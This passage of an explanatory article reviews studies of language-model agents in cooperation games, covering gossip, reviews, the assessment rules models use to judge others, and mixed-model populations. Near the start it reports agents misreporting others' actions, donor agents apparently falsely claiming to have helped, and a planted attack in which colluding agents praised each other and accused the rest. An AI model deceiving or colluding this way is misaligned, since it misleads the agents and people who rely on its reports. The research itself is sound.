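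Recipients in these experiments sometimes misreported donors' actions. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen3 agent condemned a donor that had helped. Cooperation survived these errors. It also usually survived a deliberate attack, in which Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because they checked the reports against their own experience.

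Cooperation fell further when donors could post their own accounts, averaging 58 per cent across the eight models, compared with 86 per cent when only recipients reported. It fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 for Kimi K2, and from 69 to zero for Qwen3. Llama 4 Maverick's donors helped in 15 per cent of encounters and reported truthfully in the same share, as would happen if they always claimed to have helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode always helped and always reported truthfully.

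Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still supports cooperation for most models, and five of the eight stayed above 70 per cent. But for the other three, an extra source of information made reputation less useful, and an open system could not require every member to run on one of the five.

In another experiment, agents used reputation to choose partners, the role Franks had in mind for it. Six buyers chose among six sellers and decided whether to buy a customised product or a cheaper standard one. Sellers saved money by supplying low quality, but buyers could post reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent. With o4-mini, sellers supplied high quality 82 per cent of the time even without reviews. Reviews hardly changed that figure, but they raised the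 share of customised purchases from 27 to 72 per cent. With GPT-4o mini, reviews made no difference to the agents' overall earnings.

### The rules that models use to judge others

A language model that rates other agents must use some assessment rule, even if nobody has given it one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) set out to identify these rules in 21 models. Each model read 43,200 short scenes in which one person helped or refused to help another, whom the model had previously considered good or bad. The model then had to call the first person "good" or "bad". The scenes varied in names, kind of help and wording.

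The table shows how often eight of the models approved of the donor in each situation.

| Model | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3.5 Mini** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
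| **DeepSeek R1** | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% | Simple standing |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| **Grok 2** | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | Everyone is good |

Apart from Llama 2 7B, the models give largely similar judgments about how people should treat good partners. Their judgments about how to treat bad partners differ, as do those of the four classic assessment rules. Models from the same company can follow different rules. For example, Llama 3.3 70B is close to stern judging, while Llama 2 7B rates most donors as good whatever they do. In most families, judgments shift from image scoring towards simple standing in newer and larger versions.

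A model's rule also varies somewhat with how the scene is described. On average, models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing to help a bad partner when the scene specified the need and what the helper would give up than when it was vague. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted approval by nearly 10 per cent at most.

Pires and colleagues then calculated how much people would cooperate if everyone adopted one model's verdicts. In their simulation, each agent always helps, never helps or helps only those with a good reputation, and agents tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When reputations are public and help is worth five times what the donor gives up, agents would help in about 96 per cent of encounters under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B comes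 closest to stern judging, the rule that produces the most cooperation.

The ranking changes when reputations are private. Llama 3.3 70B's rule leads to almost no cooperation because it has the same weakness as stern judging. Only rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, maintain moderate cooperation. The newer models' move towards simple standing therefore increases cooperation if a registry publishes reputations, but reduces it if each agent keeps its own.

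These figures are predictions from a simulation in which everyone follows the model's verdict without question. They are not observations of people or agents that use the models.

### What prompts change

An instruction can change how a model judges. Pires and colleagues tried four, each on the same four models:

- **Motivation.** The model should remember that its verdict may influence others and that the goal is to maximise cooperation. All four models moved towards image scoring.
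- **Signalling.** The model should consider whether its verdict rewards cooperation and discourages refusal. All four became less willing to approve of refusing a bad partner.
- **Empathy.** The model should consider what it would have done in the donor's place. Phi-4 became much more willing to approve of refusing a bad partner, while Llama 3.1 8B became harsher on almost everyone.
- **Universalisation.** The model should consider what would happen if everyone judged as it does. Llama 3.1 8B went from approving of 85 per cent of donors who helped a good partner to approving of 2 per cent.

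A model can misjudge what promotes cooperation. When the first instruction gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the goal of maximising cooperation, the model approved more often of helping bad partners (87 per cent, up from 62) and less often of refusing to help them (44 per cent, down from 70). In the simulation with public reputations, a change in that direction reduces cooperation, because it moves away from stern judging and towards image scoring.

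### Too forgiving in groups

Judging an action becomes harder when it affects several partners at once. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a public goods game with three players. Suppose each contribution doubles and the three players share the result equally. If all of them contribute 1, each gains 1. If one free rides, it gains 4/3 and the two contributors gain 1/3 each. The contributors cannot exclude the free rider from the pot, so they can punish it only by withholding their own contributions.

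Wei and colleagues searched for assessment rules and action rules that keep cooperation stable. The most robust combinations all followed the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". When both partners are good, observers approve of contributing and condemn not contributing. They also approve when a good player does not contribute because exactly one partner is bad. These requirements fix five of the twelve judgments in a rule and leave seven free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 successful rules.

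Twelve of the 128 rules are so strict that players with bad reputations have trouble regaining good ones. If too few players start with good reputations, the population can then end up with almost everyone having a bad reputation and nobody contributing.

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game, labeling the two actions with neutral letters so that words like "defect" would not influence the models' judgments. Both models behaved much like image scorers, approving of contributing and disapproving of withholding in nearly every situation, even when a contribution would benefit a known free rider.

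Extra guidance only partly changed this. One prompt described what the leading eight rules have in common, and another stated the aim of sustaining cooperation and resisting free riding. Each prompt made the models more willing to approve of withholding, mainly when both partners were bad. When exactly one partner was bad, the models still usually condemned a good player for withholding. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models tend to be too forgiving as arbiters, since a free rider can keep profiting while others contribute.

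This result covers two models released in 2025. Newer versions may judge differently, given how much the rules changed between versions in Pires and colleagues' study.

### Mixing model families

Most of these studies used the same model for every agent in a population or assumed that everyone consulted the same one. In an open system, agents from different developers will probably run on different models. Each model has its own assessment rule, so the population will contain a mix of rules even if no designer intended it. Pires and colleagues leave such populations to future work, but their figures allow an estimate.

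Suppose half the agents judge with Llama 3.3 70B and half with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama approves of 27 per cent of donors who help a bad partner and Claude approves of 96 per cent, so the two must disagree in at least 69 per cent of these cases. The gap in approval is also 69 points for donors who refuse a bad partner, but about 2 points for donors who refuse a good partner.

The effect on cooperation follows from Kessinger and colleagues' equations, if each model's users form one gossip group. Suppose all the agents are discriminators, 1 per cent of intended acts of help fail and 1 per cent of verdicts are wrong. The equations then give these results:

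| Who judges | Encounters with help |
|---|---|
| **Everyone uses Llama 3.3 70B** | 97% |
| **Everyone uses Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 87% |
| **Half use each** | 85% |

The mixed population does slightly worse than a population using either model alone, and its two halves disagree about 24 per cent of agents. The loss is modest because errors are rare and there are no defectors, so agents seldom meet a partner that anyone considers bad. With more errors or a steady supply of defectors, the models' judgements would differ more often. If agents could also switch freely among many models, the population might drift towards careless judging, as it did when Xu and colleagues let agents choose their own rules.

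Using a single model would not guarantee agreement either. If two agents describe the same refusal but only one mentions what the refuser would have given up by helping, the model could give opposite verdicts.

Giving different models the same instruction might make their judgements more similar. In Pires and colleagues' tests, the four models' approval of refusing a bad partner ranged from 1 to 70 per cent without extra instructions. Asking them to maximise cooperation narrowed the range to 0 to 48 per cent, while asking for empathy widened it to 0 to 84 per cent. None of the four instructions stated an assessment rule outright. Wei and colleagues' prompt about the leading eight came closer to doing so, but the models followed it only partly.

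A registry could avoid the problem by using one model for every verdict and publishing the results. Agents would then agree about one another even if they ran on different models. But the whole population would depend on whoever operated the registry and on the rule its model applied, including that rule's sensitivity to names and wording.
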